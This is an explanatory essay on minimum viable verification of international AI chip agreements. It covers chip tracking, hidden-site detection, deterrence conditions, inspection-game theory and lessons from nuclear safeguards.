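# Minimum viable verification of AI chips: deterring violations when perfect verification is unavailable

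## What an AI chip agreement would have to check

Verification means finding out whether another party is keeping to agreed rules. In arms control, inspectors have long counted missiles and measured uranium, and satellites have photographed what governments try to hide. Since the early 2020s, researchers have been asking whether states could check limits on AI in a similar way, mostly by tracking the specialised chips it runs on. Two rival governments may both fear what very capable AI could do, such as making weapons of mass destruction easier to build, and still refuse to hold back while the other could be advancing in secret.

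Published definitions of verification require less than certainty. In June 2025 the UN Scientific Advisory Board, in *Verification of Frontier AI*, described it as one party's ability to attest to the actions of another. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) look for information that settles "with a high degree of confidence" whether someone has broken export rules. Computer scientists use the word for an easier task, examining a system that they control. Trager (2025) points out in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments* that between states, somebody else controls the system and is trying to convince the verifier that it has the right properties.

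*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls the party that wants to show its compliance the prover and the party that checks it the verifier, names that also come from computer security. When two states limit each other, each plays both roles, unless they have an international body do the checking, as most states do for civilian nuclear material.

*Minimum viable verification* means the smallest set of checks that would make violating a given agreement unattractive, even if some violations could go undetected. The phrase is a working label rather than an established term. The closest terms in meaning are "adequate" and "effective" verification, which arms-control specialists have long argued over. The closest match in wording is in *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum that calls for a "minimum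 viable slapdash deal" to buy time for building better tools.

A check that misses some violations can still be worth having because it makes evasion more expensive, as Avellar and Grunewald argue for export controls. Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier might settle for being 90 per cent sure of the other side's compliance, which is different from catching 90 per cent of violations. Suppose a government initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival will cheat, and its checks would catch cheating 70 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the checks find nothing, the chance that the rival is honest is 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), or about 89 per cent. A more suspicious government, starting from even odds, would need checks that catch nearly nine violations in ten to be equally sure.

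### Why chips

AI chips are used to train models and to run them. In training, the chips run huge quantities of data through a model and repeatedly adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. Running the trained model, for example to answer a user's question, is called inference. The largest training runs use many thousands of linked chips for months. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers it requires.

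The most capable models have tended to come from the largest training runs, so training computation is a useful but imperfect proxy for how capable a model will be. MIRI, a Californian research institute that favours strict international limits on AI, notes in its *Summary* (2026) that most chips that can run a model can also train one. Somebody therefore has to check any operator's claim to be doing only inference.

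The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives five reasons for building verification around computing power. Frontier AI requires it, and the amount used in training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. It is detectable, since it sits in large clusters and data centres, and it is countable. It is also excludable, meaning one party can keep it from another, which is hardly possible with data or algorithms because anyone can copy them. Finally, few firms make the chips, and one of them, TSMC of Taiwan, manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

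Other inputs meet these criteria less well. Baker and colleagues think accounting for chips would be less intrusive than accounting for electricity, which has too many other uses, or algorithms, which take up almost no space. MIRI recommends tracking chips rather than data centres because many data centres are never used to train AI and the chip supply chain is easier to secure.

Chips are only a proxy for AI capability. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same computation, and a model can gain abilities without a new training run when its operator lets it reason for longer at inference. A state could therefore comply fully with a chip agreement and still develop a capability that the drafters had wanted to know about in advance. More verification would not fix this, so the parties would have to revise the rule.

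### A reference agreement

The rule in an agreement determines what a verifier needs to see. Here, the rule is that two rival states must each declare in advance any training run above a set number of FLOP, the compute threshold. An undeclared run above the threshold is a violation. Daley (2026) uses nearly the same case in *Proving the Negative*, with the United States and China as the parties. In his version, AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters keep tamper-evident records. A jointly run secretariat compares those records with chip inventories and asks for access when they do not match.

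Under this agreement, either state may train a model of any size, provided that the other knows. Daley chose this case because an agreement to give warning is weaker than one that limits capability, and so perhaps easier to reach, at least while neither side believes that a short lead would be permanent.

The threshold an agreement sets for illegal training runs greatly changes the task of verifying it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four of them would ban training runs above a set size, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold spread. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts commonly use as a unit of computing capacity, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual in training, and a well-run job gets perhaps 40 per cent of that. At this rate, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would keep 10,000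 H100s busy for about a month, or 1,000 of them for most of a year. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would need 100,000 of them for most of a year. A violator can therefore use a smaller cluster, which is easier to hide, but would have to keep it hidden for longer.

### Three questions for the verifier

*Are all chips accounted for?* New chips leave a small number of factories and should arrive at declared sites. A violator would use smugglers, shell companies or resellers to divert some on the way.

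*Are there hidden sites?* Millions of AI chips already exist, and a state that joins the agreement could leave some of them off its first declaration. The verifier would then have to find the undeclared buildings that hold them.

An agreement would have to check whether declared chips are being used as declared. The operator of a registered data centre could report that it is serving customers while using part of the centre to train a model.

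This division follows Koopmanschap and Barten, who describe preventing uncontrolled acquisition, detecting hidden capacity and preventing escape from control. The questions overlap, so answering one can make another easier. If the verifier could track every new chip from the factory, it would need to search for hidden sites only once, when the agreement starts, because no new chips could reach them afterwards.

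Baker and colleagues divide the same problem into four parts, three of which concern chips that the verifier already knows about. For these chips, the verifier must check whether the declared job happened as described, whether it obeys the rules, and whether the chips also did something that nobody reported. The second check is nearly trivial under the reference agreement, which permits any declared run that has the agreed monitoring. The other two matter more, because someone cheating at a known site would either describe training as inference or leave some chip time out of the report.

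A violator needs only one route past the checks. Suppose checks on new chips would catch a diversion 90 per cent of the time, checks on declared chips would catch misuse 90 per cent of the time, and searches would find a hidden site 30 per cent of the time. A sensible violator would build a hidden site, and the chance of detection would be 30 per cent even if either of the higher figures rose to 99 per cent. Baker and colleagues qualify this weakest-link rule in two ways. The least risky route may cost so much that the violator prefers another, and a violator might combine breaches along several routes, each too small to notice.

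The rule matters because most research effort has gone elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed eight proposals, which focus more on monitoring known chips than on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. They also expect the search for hidden sites to fail first as the threshold falls, because a small facility looks like any other building. They studied only technical feasibility and left out legal and political obstacles.

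### Why some violations will escape notice

One reason is that the forbidden activity looks like the permitted one. A satellite photograph of an undeclared missile silo is evidence of a violation, but a fermenter may hold beer, vaccine or a biological weapon. Daley takes this comparison from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe and places AI clusters between the two, because they are large and visible like silos, but the same cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A verifier that finds the building therefore still has to learn what the cluster is used for.

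Checking whether a run stayed under the threshold could expose the prover's secrets. A verifier might ask for chip inventories, wiring plans, utilisation figures, network traffic and details of the job itself. From these it could also learn how fast the other state can mobilise computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and how a leading laboratory organises its work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls this the transparency-security tradeoff. Confidential computing, a feature of recent chips, partly addresses the problem by letting two parties run an agreed program on private data and see only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute, the nonprofit OpenMined and the AI company Anthropic have tried it out together. But industry built the feature for commercial use, and Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks it might be foolhardy to rely on it against a determined attempt by the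 United States or China to defeat it. The verifier also has to keep some details of its tests secret, because a prover that knows exactly what a test checks can arrange to pass it.

Measurements also go wrong at some rate, even when nobody tampers with them. A power meter outside the chips can help detect training, because training repeats the same cycle of calculation thousands of times and power use rises and falls in a regular beat. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a detector that picks out this beat when someone hides training inside declared inference. The detector worked against many kinds of disguise and became less effective only when the violator varied the real work in each cycle. Over a long training run, it caught most of the disguised runs within a day, but not all.

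Two numbers matter for any such sensor: the detection probability, which is the chance of detecting a violation of a stated size within a stated time, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of compliant cases wrongly flagged. Making a sensor more sensitive usually raises both. A weekly check with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, applied to 200 compliant sites, would wrongly flag two of them each week on average.

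The last difficulty is that the verifier may not trust the equipment. The prover houses and guards the chips, and a chip's log of its own activity is only as trustworthy as the people who designed the chip and those who have had physical access to it since. The prover may also fear that a foreign supplier has built in a back door. A separate monitoring device raises the same problem, because both sides must then trust whoever built it. To avoid this, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that copies a cluster's traffic for later checking and contains no processor that both sides must trust. The design is schematic and does not cover undeclared chips.

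Sending inspectors does not remove the difficulty either. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to Avellar and Grunewald, the men allegedly set out non-working replicas of servers, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of equipment that had already gone to China. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

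Engineering could shrink some of these gaps, but experts disagree widely about how far. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that estimates for developing on-chip verification good enough for use between states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. Baker and colleagues are hopeful about the long run, but they expect that a determined state could get around both on-chip features and external devices until much more research is done.

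### What exists in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no treaty requires a state to let another state check its AI chips. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (War on the Rocks, 2026) points out that the dialogue and incident channel the United States and China agreed to in September include no means of verification.

The closest thing in force to such an agreement is the enforcement of US export controls, under which the United States checks buyers but no one checks the United States. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the controls again, including for overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The department's export bureau is short of money and works with outdated technology. Avellar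 and Grunewald list ten verification methods that the bureau or private auditors could put in place within about a year. They rate three as highly effective, all of which establish where a chip is. They rate no method for checking what a chip is being used for above medium.

Researchers are working on that harder question with small test set-ups, far short of the thousands of chips that a run at the threshold would involve. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot system on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, with network taps and a procedure for rerunning samples of declared work. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the start-up Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes both its failures and its successes. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses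 measurements from a single H200.

Designs for full systems are further along than the hardware. A MIRI working paper from June, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), describes a system that rival states could quickly fit to existing data centres. Harack expects a complete and robust system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. Pressure to shorten that time has come from inside the industry. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). In late November, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by American, Chinese and other researchers, judged that the available mechanisms vary in maturity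 and that it will take more research and testing to find arrangements both governments could accept.

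## How a chance of being caught deters a violation

A state tempted to break an agreement compares what it would gain with what it would lose if the other side found out. Its decision depends on how likely the verifier is to detect the violation, how soon, what consequences would follow, and how much hiding it would cost. If detection is fast, the consequences are serious and hiding is expensive, a verifier can still deter violations even if it would miss many of them. Tax offices rely on the same reasoning when they audit only a small share of returns.

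### The condition for deterrence

Suppose that a state has signed the reference agreement and is considering a secret training run above the threshold. Its decision depends on five quantities:

- G, the gain from a violation that nobody detects
- L, the loss that follows detection, such as sanctions or the end of the agreement
- p, the detection probability
- k, the share of the gain that the violator keeps even after detection
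- c, the evasion cost, which is the extra compute, money or time it spends on hiding

If the run stays secret, which happens with probability 1 − p, the state gains G. If the verifier detects it, the state keeps kG and loses L. It pays c either way. On average, cheating brings

(1 − p)G + p(kG − L) − c

Complying brings nothing extra, so cheating does not pay when this sum is below zero. That means G − c < p((1 − k)G + L), or

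p > (G − c) / ((1 − k)G + L)

The numerator is the violator's profit if the run goes undetected. The denominator is how much worse off the violator is if caught, since it forfeits part of its gain, (1 − k)G, and also suffers L. The units are arbitrary, so the four cases below use small round numbers.

| Case | G | L | k | c | p must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt detection, free evasion | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
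| Late detection | 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Late detection, half the penalty | 10 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00, so nothing deters |
| Prompt detection, costly evasion | 10 | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0.30 |

Late detection can fail to deter a violation, however good the sensors are. When the violator keeps half its gain and the penalty is 5, even certain detection leaves it no worse off than complying. No detection probability is high enough to deter a violation once kG is at least L + c. Late detection is a serious worry for AI because a finished model is a file, and no inspector could be sure of finding every copy. For a secret training run, k is therefore likely to be low during the run and high once it ends.

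*Seal, Then Sample* (2026), a paper on auditing AI inference, uses a condition that matches the worst case, k = 1. The chance of an audit, times the chance that the audit detects cheating, times the penalty, must exceed the gain from cheating. If auditors check one job in ten and detect 90% of the cheating in the jobs they check, the penalty must be more than 11 times the gain. The paper counts only enforceable penalties.

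Larger penalties can make up for weak detection, but the penalty needed rises quickly as the chance of detection falls. With k and c at zero, the condition becomes p > G / (G + L), which *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) applies to audits of private records. A 10 per cent chance of detection deters only if the penalty is more than nine times the gain, and a 5 per cent chance only if it is more than 19 times the gain. Imposing a penalty usually hurts the state that imposes it too, so a violator may doubt a threat that large.

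Evasion cost deters more than a penalty of the same size, because the violator incurs it whether or not it is caught. In the first row of the table, adding 1 to the penalty lowers the required detection probability from 50 to 48 per cent, while adding 1 to the evasion cost lowers it to 45. But the violator chooses how much to spend on hiding, and hiding can reduce p. Suppose the verifier would catch an undisguised run 60 per cent of the time, which is enough to deter. If a disguise costing 2 cuts that to 30 per cent, cheating brings an average gain of 10 − 2 − 0.3 × 20 = 2, so the violator is no longer deterred. A verifier therefore has to apply the condition to each disguise it can think of, using that disguise's cost and detection probability.

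False alarms weaken deterrence as well. If a compliant state runs a risk f of suffering the loss L by mistake, it loses fL on average, and the numerator grows to G − c + fL. In the first case, a 10 per cent risk of wrongful punishment raises the required detection probability from 50 to 55 per cent. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter in a book on the mathematics of verification, observes that both sides want to avoid false alarms, so inspection is not a contest in which one side's loss is always the other's gain.

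The condition assumes that a state cares only about its average payoff. The detection probability needed to deter a violation would be lower for a cautious state and higher for one willing to take risks.

### How fast is fast enough

*Agreements Have a Clock*, by the Texas A&M University economist Gan (2026), applies this reasoning to an agreement between two rival states to pause AI development. Each state's illustrative payoff is 2.5 if both keep to the pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances and succeeds, and 1.0 if the other side finds out in time and both go back to racing. Compared with complying, a state gains 0.7 if its cheating succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught in time, so deterring cheating requires a detection probability of 0.7 / (0.7 + 1.5), or about 32 per cent. The only penalty in the model is the end of the pause.

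When the chance of being caught is exactly 32 per cent, cheating is no better than complying. A state that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time, so deterrence at this level depends entirely on the other state making the same calculation and acting on it.

The verifier must also find the violation before the cheat catches up with its paused rival, or it doesn't count towards the 32 per cent. Catching up takes 12 months if the cheating starts on the first day of the pause. Both states keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later goes faster. Gan calculates that it needs 8.6 months if it begins a year into the pause, and 5.7 months if it begins after two years. Guaranteed detection within ten months would therefore be fast enough at first but too slow a year later.

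To keep the same 32 per cent chance within the shorter time, the states would have to double their monitoring over those two years. In the example, after about 19 months the cost of doing so outweighs the benefit of the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to nearly 32 months. Close rivals have less time. If the state that is six months behind has as much computing power as the leader, it catches up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring from the start.

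The reference agreement has a similar deadline, the end of the undeclared run, although it does not freeze anyone's progress. That deadline also comes sooner as a state's hidden capacity grows.

### Repeated checks

A weak check can become a useful one through repetition. If each check has a probability q of noticing a violation, and the checks are independent, the chance that at least one of n checks notices it is

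1 − (1 − q)^n

If each monthly check has a 5 per cent chance of catching a violation, the chance of catching it is 46 per cent over a year and 71 per cent over two years. The chance passes the 50 per cent needed in the first case of the table after 14 months.

Checks made after the violator has secured its gain deter less, so short violations have an advantage. With the same monthly check, which has a 5 per cent chance of detection, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP would face one check on 10,000 H100s. On 1,000 H100s it would face nine, for a total chance of about 37 per cent. The smaller cluster is easier to hide, which makes the difference in detection chances smaller.

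The formula overstates the chance of detection when the checks share a weakness. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the violator has found a disguise that always fools the sensor, and that otherwise the sensor has a 10 per cent chance of detecting the violation each month. The average monthly chance is still 5 per cent, but the chance of detection over a year is 36 per cent, not the 46 per cent the formula gives, and it can never pass 50 per cent however long the checks continue. A state can practise against its own copy of a known sensor until it finds such a disguise, so a verifier that repeats one test should not assume that the checks are independent.

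False alarms add up by the same formula. A weekly check that wrongly flags a compliant site 1 per cent of the time has a 41 per cent chance of flagging that site at least once in a year.

A violator may also be able to secretly rerun the random draw that decides which records an auditor sees, repeating it until its bad record escapes. It is then caught only if every draw selects that record, so five attempts reduce a 10 per cent chance of detection to one in 100,000. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* calculates that the penalty would then have to be 99,999 times the gain to deter the violation. Its design makes the prover commit to a list of its records before the draw and treats a missing record as a failed audit. The design cannot detect records that the prover left off the list, a problem similar to that of hidden data centres.

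### The covert adversary

Cryptographers came to a similar idea while studying how people who distrust each other can calculate something together without revealing their private data. They had usually planned for one of two opponents. A "semi-honest" opponent follows the procedure but tries to learn more than it should, and a "malicious" one will do anything. Protection against malicious opponents was slow and took a lot of computation. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, proposed planning for an opponent in between, who is willing to cheat but only if they expect to get away with it. They thought this described much of business, politics and diplomacy, where getting caught is embarrassing and damages a reputation.

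Their procedures guarantee a minimum chance of catching a cheat, which they call the deterrence factor. In one procedure, one party prepares several scrambled copies of the calculation, and the other opens all but one to check them. A party that tampers with one copy escapes only if that copy stays closed, so with ten copies it is caught about 90 per cent of the time. Three copies are enough to guarantee a 50 per cent chance of catching a cheat, after allowing for another way to cheat. The strictest version of the definition also ensures that a cheat who is caught learns nothing. Aumann and Lindell remark that the law would deter fewer bank robbers if those who were caught could keep the money. In the terms used above, they want k to be zero.

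The model suits treaties because a state that wanted to defy the monitoring openly could withdraw instead. A verifier does not have to stop a prover from smashing the sensors, provided that it would notice and that the agreement treats this as a violation. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors may presume a violation when a state will not cooperate, and that an AI agreement could include the same rule.

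*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) explicitly assumes a covert adversary. In its proposal, the prover records what its chips did, and the verifier later reruns some of the recorded jobs. The prover does not know which jobs the verifier will pick, so it risks being caught with every false record.

This works only if a mismatch is hard to explain away. AI chips round their results, and the rounding can vary with the software and with how many requests the chip handles at once, so a cheat could blame a mismatch on rounding. Cankaya found that common inference software nearly always gives exactly the same result when these conditions are the same. If the prover has to report them, it can no longer use that excuse.

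A victim may also need to convince others. In the original covert model, the honest party knows that the other has cheated but cannot prove it to anyone else. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) describes a 2012 version in which the honest party can produce evidence that any third party can check. This affects L for states, because allies are more likely to join sanctions if they can examine the evidence themselves.

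The comparison with cryptography is limited because a verifier looking for an undeclared building has to estimate its chance of finding one, and the estimate could be wrong. Aumann and Lindell could prove mathematically that their minimum detection probability holds against every possible way of cheating.

### Why inspections should be random

The covert model does not cover when and where a verifier with limited resources should look. Dresher (1962) studied this question for the RAND Corporation in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*. In this kind of problem, which mathematicians call an inspection game, an inspector can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as weapons leaving an assembly line or tremors that might be secret nuclear tests. The other side tries to commit a violation undetected.

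A small example shows why both sides should behave unpredictably. Suppose that the inspector can make one visit in two months, and that the other side has time for one violation. The violator gains 1 if the violation goes undetected and loses 1 if it is detected. If the inspector always came in the same month, the violator would act in the other one.

The inspector's best strategy is to visit in the first month with probability 1/3 and otherwise in the second. Violating in the first month then gains the violator 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 on average. Waiting gains the same, because there is a 1/3 chance that the visit has already happened and the second month is safe, and otherwise the violator complies and gains nothing. The violator also has to randomise, violating in the first month with probability 1/3, because the inspector could predict a fixed plan and time the visit to match.

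von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, gives the solution for any number of periods and inspections. With one visit in twelve months and the same payoffs, the inspector should give each of the first eleven months a chance of 1/13 and the last month 2/13. The violator still expects to come away with 11/13 of the full gain, or 85 per cent. Randomness makes the best use of a visit, but one visit a year is too few to deter anybody with these payoffs. von Stengel also shows that the best schedule does not depend on how many violations have already succeeded, which is convenient because an inspector would not know.

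An inspector can do better by announcing its strategy in advance. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, pointed out that the inspector can say how often it will inspect, but the other side can't reasonably announce how often it will cheat because it has promised to comply. In Maschler's model, a detected violation is bad for both sides, since the inspector would have preferred no violation.

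In the two-month example, the inspector would announce that the chance of a first-month visit is 1/3, then use a lottery to decide when to visit. It would keep the date secret, because announcing it would ruin the inspection. With a 1/3 chance of a visit, the violator gains nothing by acting in the first month, and with a slightly higher chance it would lose. It therefore complies as long as a visit may still come. The inspector never catches anyone, but it is better off than if it had kept its strategy secret.

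Once an inspector has used its last visit, the other side can violate freely. *On the Inspection Game* describes a case in which a firm can dump toxic waste on any of 20 days, an inspector can watch on only one of them, and legal disposal costs half as much as being caught. The inspector's best strategy is to use its visit on the first day with 50% probability, which would leave the other 19 days unguarded. An AI agreement with a fixed yearly quota of visits would have the same flaw. Deciding on visits by a new lottery each month would avoid it, but neither side would know in advance how many visits there would be.

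*Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* finds that an inspector should put all its effort into one randomly chosen place if each extra unit of effort improves detection more than the last, and spread its effort evenly if each extra unit improves detection less. Suppose that a full team would find a violation at a data centre 80 per cent of the time, and half a team only 30 per cent. Sending the full team to one of two centres at random gives a 40 per cent chance of catching a violation at either, compared with 30 per cent if the team is split. If half a team could find a violation 60 per cent of the time, splitting the team would be better.

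### When the stakes are very large

Critics of AI agreements argue that the gain from cheating would be too great for a chance of being caught to deter it. If the first state to build superintelligent AI could dominate all the others, no sanction would outweigh that gain. In the first case of the table, raising G from 10 to 100 while leaving L at 10 raises the required detection probability from 50 to 91 per cent. If the violator also keeps a tenth of its gain after detection, no detection probability is high enough to deter it.

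One reply is that monitoring also reduces what a violator can gain. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) accepts that states could suddenly defect from an agreement based on verification, but argues that they would struggle to build a large lead before the others responded. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise sees verification and enforcement as ways to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, the main reason for racing. A programme that has to stay hidden is also likely to be smaller and slower than an open one. These arguments depend on early detection and are weak when a violator needs only a few weeks.

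Another reply is that a state caught cheating loses more when the stakes are higher. In Gan's example, a state values sole control of advanced AI at 4 and survival itself at 1. If control were worth 40, the detection probability needed to deter cheating would rise from 32 to about 66 per cent, but it would never exceed 70 per cent, however valuable control became. This limit exists because a state that is caught loses the safety of the pause and returns to a race in which it may lose control, or face a catastrophe that makes control worthless. The ceiling depends on the assumed chances of catastrophe, which are 10 per cent if both sides pause and 40 per cent if both race. If leaders thought racing only slightly more dangerous than pausing, the ceiling would approach 100 per cent.

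*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) goes further and argues that the race to superintelligence is so dangerous that a well-informed state would not want to cheat on a rival who was complying. The critics assume a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. The paper argues that the race is instead a trust dilemma, where each side prefers mutual restraint and would cheat only out of fear that the other was cheating.

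Verification then only has to reassure each state that its rival will hold back, which is much easier. Suppose that a state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back, 8 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. It should hold back if it is more than 50 per cent sure that its rival will too. The imperfect checks in the earlier example, which left a government about 89 per cent sure of its rival's honesty, would be more than enough.

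Whether a government needs deterring depends on what its leaders believe about superintelligent AI. A government that fears losing control of the technology has little reason to cheat, but one that expects to control it and use it to rule faces a prisoner's dilemma and needs a real deterrent. A verifier cannot easily tell which kind of government it is dealing with, so designing the checks only for the first kind would be rash.

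The danger of a race also makes the threat to resume racing less believable. When Gan replaces the illustrative risks with those from the scenario the model is based on, an immediate race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, and a leader who discovered cheating would rather stay paused than race. Cheating would then go unpunished, so no amount of monitoring would deter it until about six months of safety research had made a race less dangerous.

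### Misjudged odds and divided governments

A violator decides whether to cheat based on its own estimate of p, the chance of detection. Suppose it takes a chance of at least 50 per cent to deter it. If it thinks the chance is 45 per cent, it will cheat even though the true chance is 60 per cent. Publishing inspection rates and showing that sensors work can correct such underestimates, and setting the detection probability well above the minimum leaves a margin for those that remain.

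Governments sometimes cheat under inspection. NIPP (2021), an American defence think tank, studied four past violations that nobody disputes, two of them involving weapons of mass destruction, and all four went on for years. *Inspection games in arms control*, a survey from 1996, mentions what many saw as failures of nuclear safeguards in Iraq and North Korea. Such cases show that deterrence can fail, perhaps because a government misjudged the odds or correctly decided that cheating was worth it. But we can learn little from them about how often deterrence works. According to *Inspector Leadership*, inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases, though some would presumably have complied without inspections.

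A violator also has reasons to overestimate p. It can test a disguise against a copy of a power meter, but it cannot test whether a foreign intelligence service has already broken into its networks or whether an engineer is about to talk. Baker and colleagues treat whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence as separate layers of verification, and say that the first two depend on how many accomplices there are and how loyal or convincing they are. If 500 people knew about a secret run, and each had an independent 0.2 per cent chance of exposing it within a year, the chance of exposure would be 63 per cent. A government that hand-picked its staff and watched them closely could make that chance much lower.

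The formula also treats a government as a single decision-maker. But the head of a secret programme might get the credit for success while the rest of the country bore the sanctions. L would then be small for that official, who could find a violation attractive even though it was bad for the state. Penalties aimed at individuals would help. Disagreement within the government might also help, because officials who opposed the violation would have a motive to reveal it.

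A verifier that does not trust its rival to weigh the risks sensibly has to plan to catch violations. In Gan's example, this takes much more monitoring than deterrence. Cutting a secret programme's chance of success from 68 to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring, which is more than three times the amount either state would agree to pay for.

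## Deciding how much verification is enough

The condition for deterrence gives the chance of detection that a verifier needs, but a figure such as 50 per cent means little by itself. The same checks might have a 50 per cent chance of noticing a run on 100,000 chips that lasts a year, and almost no chance of noticing one on 1,000 chips that lasts a week. To say whether a set of checks is good enough, negotiators have to agree on four numbers:

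- the smallest violation that matters
- the probability of detecting a violation of that size
- the time within which detection has to come
- the false-alarm rate that both sides will tolerate

For the reference agreement, a full standard might require a 60 per cent chance of detecting an undeclared run of 10²⁶ FLOP within 200 days of its start, and at most a 5 per cent chance each year of wrongly accusing a compliant state. Without the limit on false accusations, a verifier could meet the detection requirement by accusing every state.

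Reducing false alarms usually means missing more violations. Suppose inspectors measure all the computation at a declared data centre over a year and compare the total with the operator's report. Measurements are never exact, so the two totals will differ a little even if the operator reports honestly. If the errors follow a bell curve and the inspectors accept a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, they will catch a hidden run three times the size of a typical error (one standard deviation) 91 per cent of the time. If they cut false alarms to 1 per cent, they will catch the same run only 75 per cent of the time, and at 0.1 per cent only 46 per cent of the time.

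The amount of verification needed also depends on the size of the site. In a year, 10,000 H100s can do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP of useful work. If a typical error is 2 per cent of that, inspectors would almost certainly notice a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP. At a site with 100,000 H100s, the same 2 per cent is ten times as much computation, and they would notice the run only 11 per cent of the time. If a standard allows the same percentage of error at every site, the largest sites can therefore hide the most computation.

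### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

American officials had to defend imperfect verification of arms agreements decades before AI chips became a concern. In 1979 Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, told the Senate that no arms agreement could be absolutely verifiable. He was defending SALT II, a treaty with the Soviet Union on long-range missiles and bombers. He considered verification "adequate" if the United States could detect any evasion large enough to pose a significant risk in time to respond.

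The Reagan administration considered that standard too lax and demanded "effective" verification instead. But when its veteran negotiator Paul Nitze explained the new term to senators in 1988, in discussing the INF Treaty, his test was much the same. If the other side broke the limits in any militarily significant way, the United States should be able to detect it in time to respond effectively and deny the violator the benefit. These similar definitions supported very different amounts of checking. SALT II had relied on satellites and other means that each side operated from outside, while the INF Treaty, which abolished a whole class of missiles, sent inspectors to bases and a missile factory.

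Both definitions cover the size of the violation and the time allowed for detecting it, but not the detection probability or false-alarm rate, so senators could disagree about whether a treaty met the definition. In 1992 the first Bush administration added that verification should reveal patterns of smaller violations. Without that requirement, a state could cheat many times just below the level that mattered.

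Whether a violation is militarily significant depends on how much each side already has. When both superpowers owned thousands of warheads, a dozen hidden missiles would have changed little. Daley warns that some nuclear agreements rested partly on this parity, which may be absent from an AI race that could give the winner a lasting monopoly. If a single training run could bring such a monopoly, even one prohibited run would matter, and a verifier would have to miss very few. If no single run could, an agreement meant only to give warning could tolerate more misses.

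### The nuclear inspectors' numbers

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has set numerical goals. The goals in its 1972 model agreement are timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of material, and deterrence through "the risk of early detection". A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb.

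| Material | Significant quantity | Time allowed for detection |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium, and the 8 kg figure allows for manufacturing losses. Critics argue that a skilled designer would need much less. The detection times roughly follow how long a state would take to turn each material into bomb parts. The IAEA estimates that this would take seven to ten days for plutonium already in metal form, so detection within a month could still come too late.

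When the agency plans how many items to measure, it typically works with detection probabilities between 20 and 90 per cent, depending on the material and the facility, and false-alarm rates of 5 per cent or less. These goals are harder to meet at large plants, as they would be at large data centres. Japan's Rokkasho plant was designed to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so a measurement error of 1 per cent would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also need cameras, seals and frequent visits.

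The historical record of nuclear verification is encouraging. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, agreements limiting American and Soviet arsenals, and test bans. For each type of agreement, the strongest verification system in wide use had no known major failure and detected every known serious attempt to cheat. This evidence is limited, because there were only a few such attempts and the record would not include a violation that nobody discovered.

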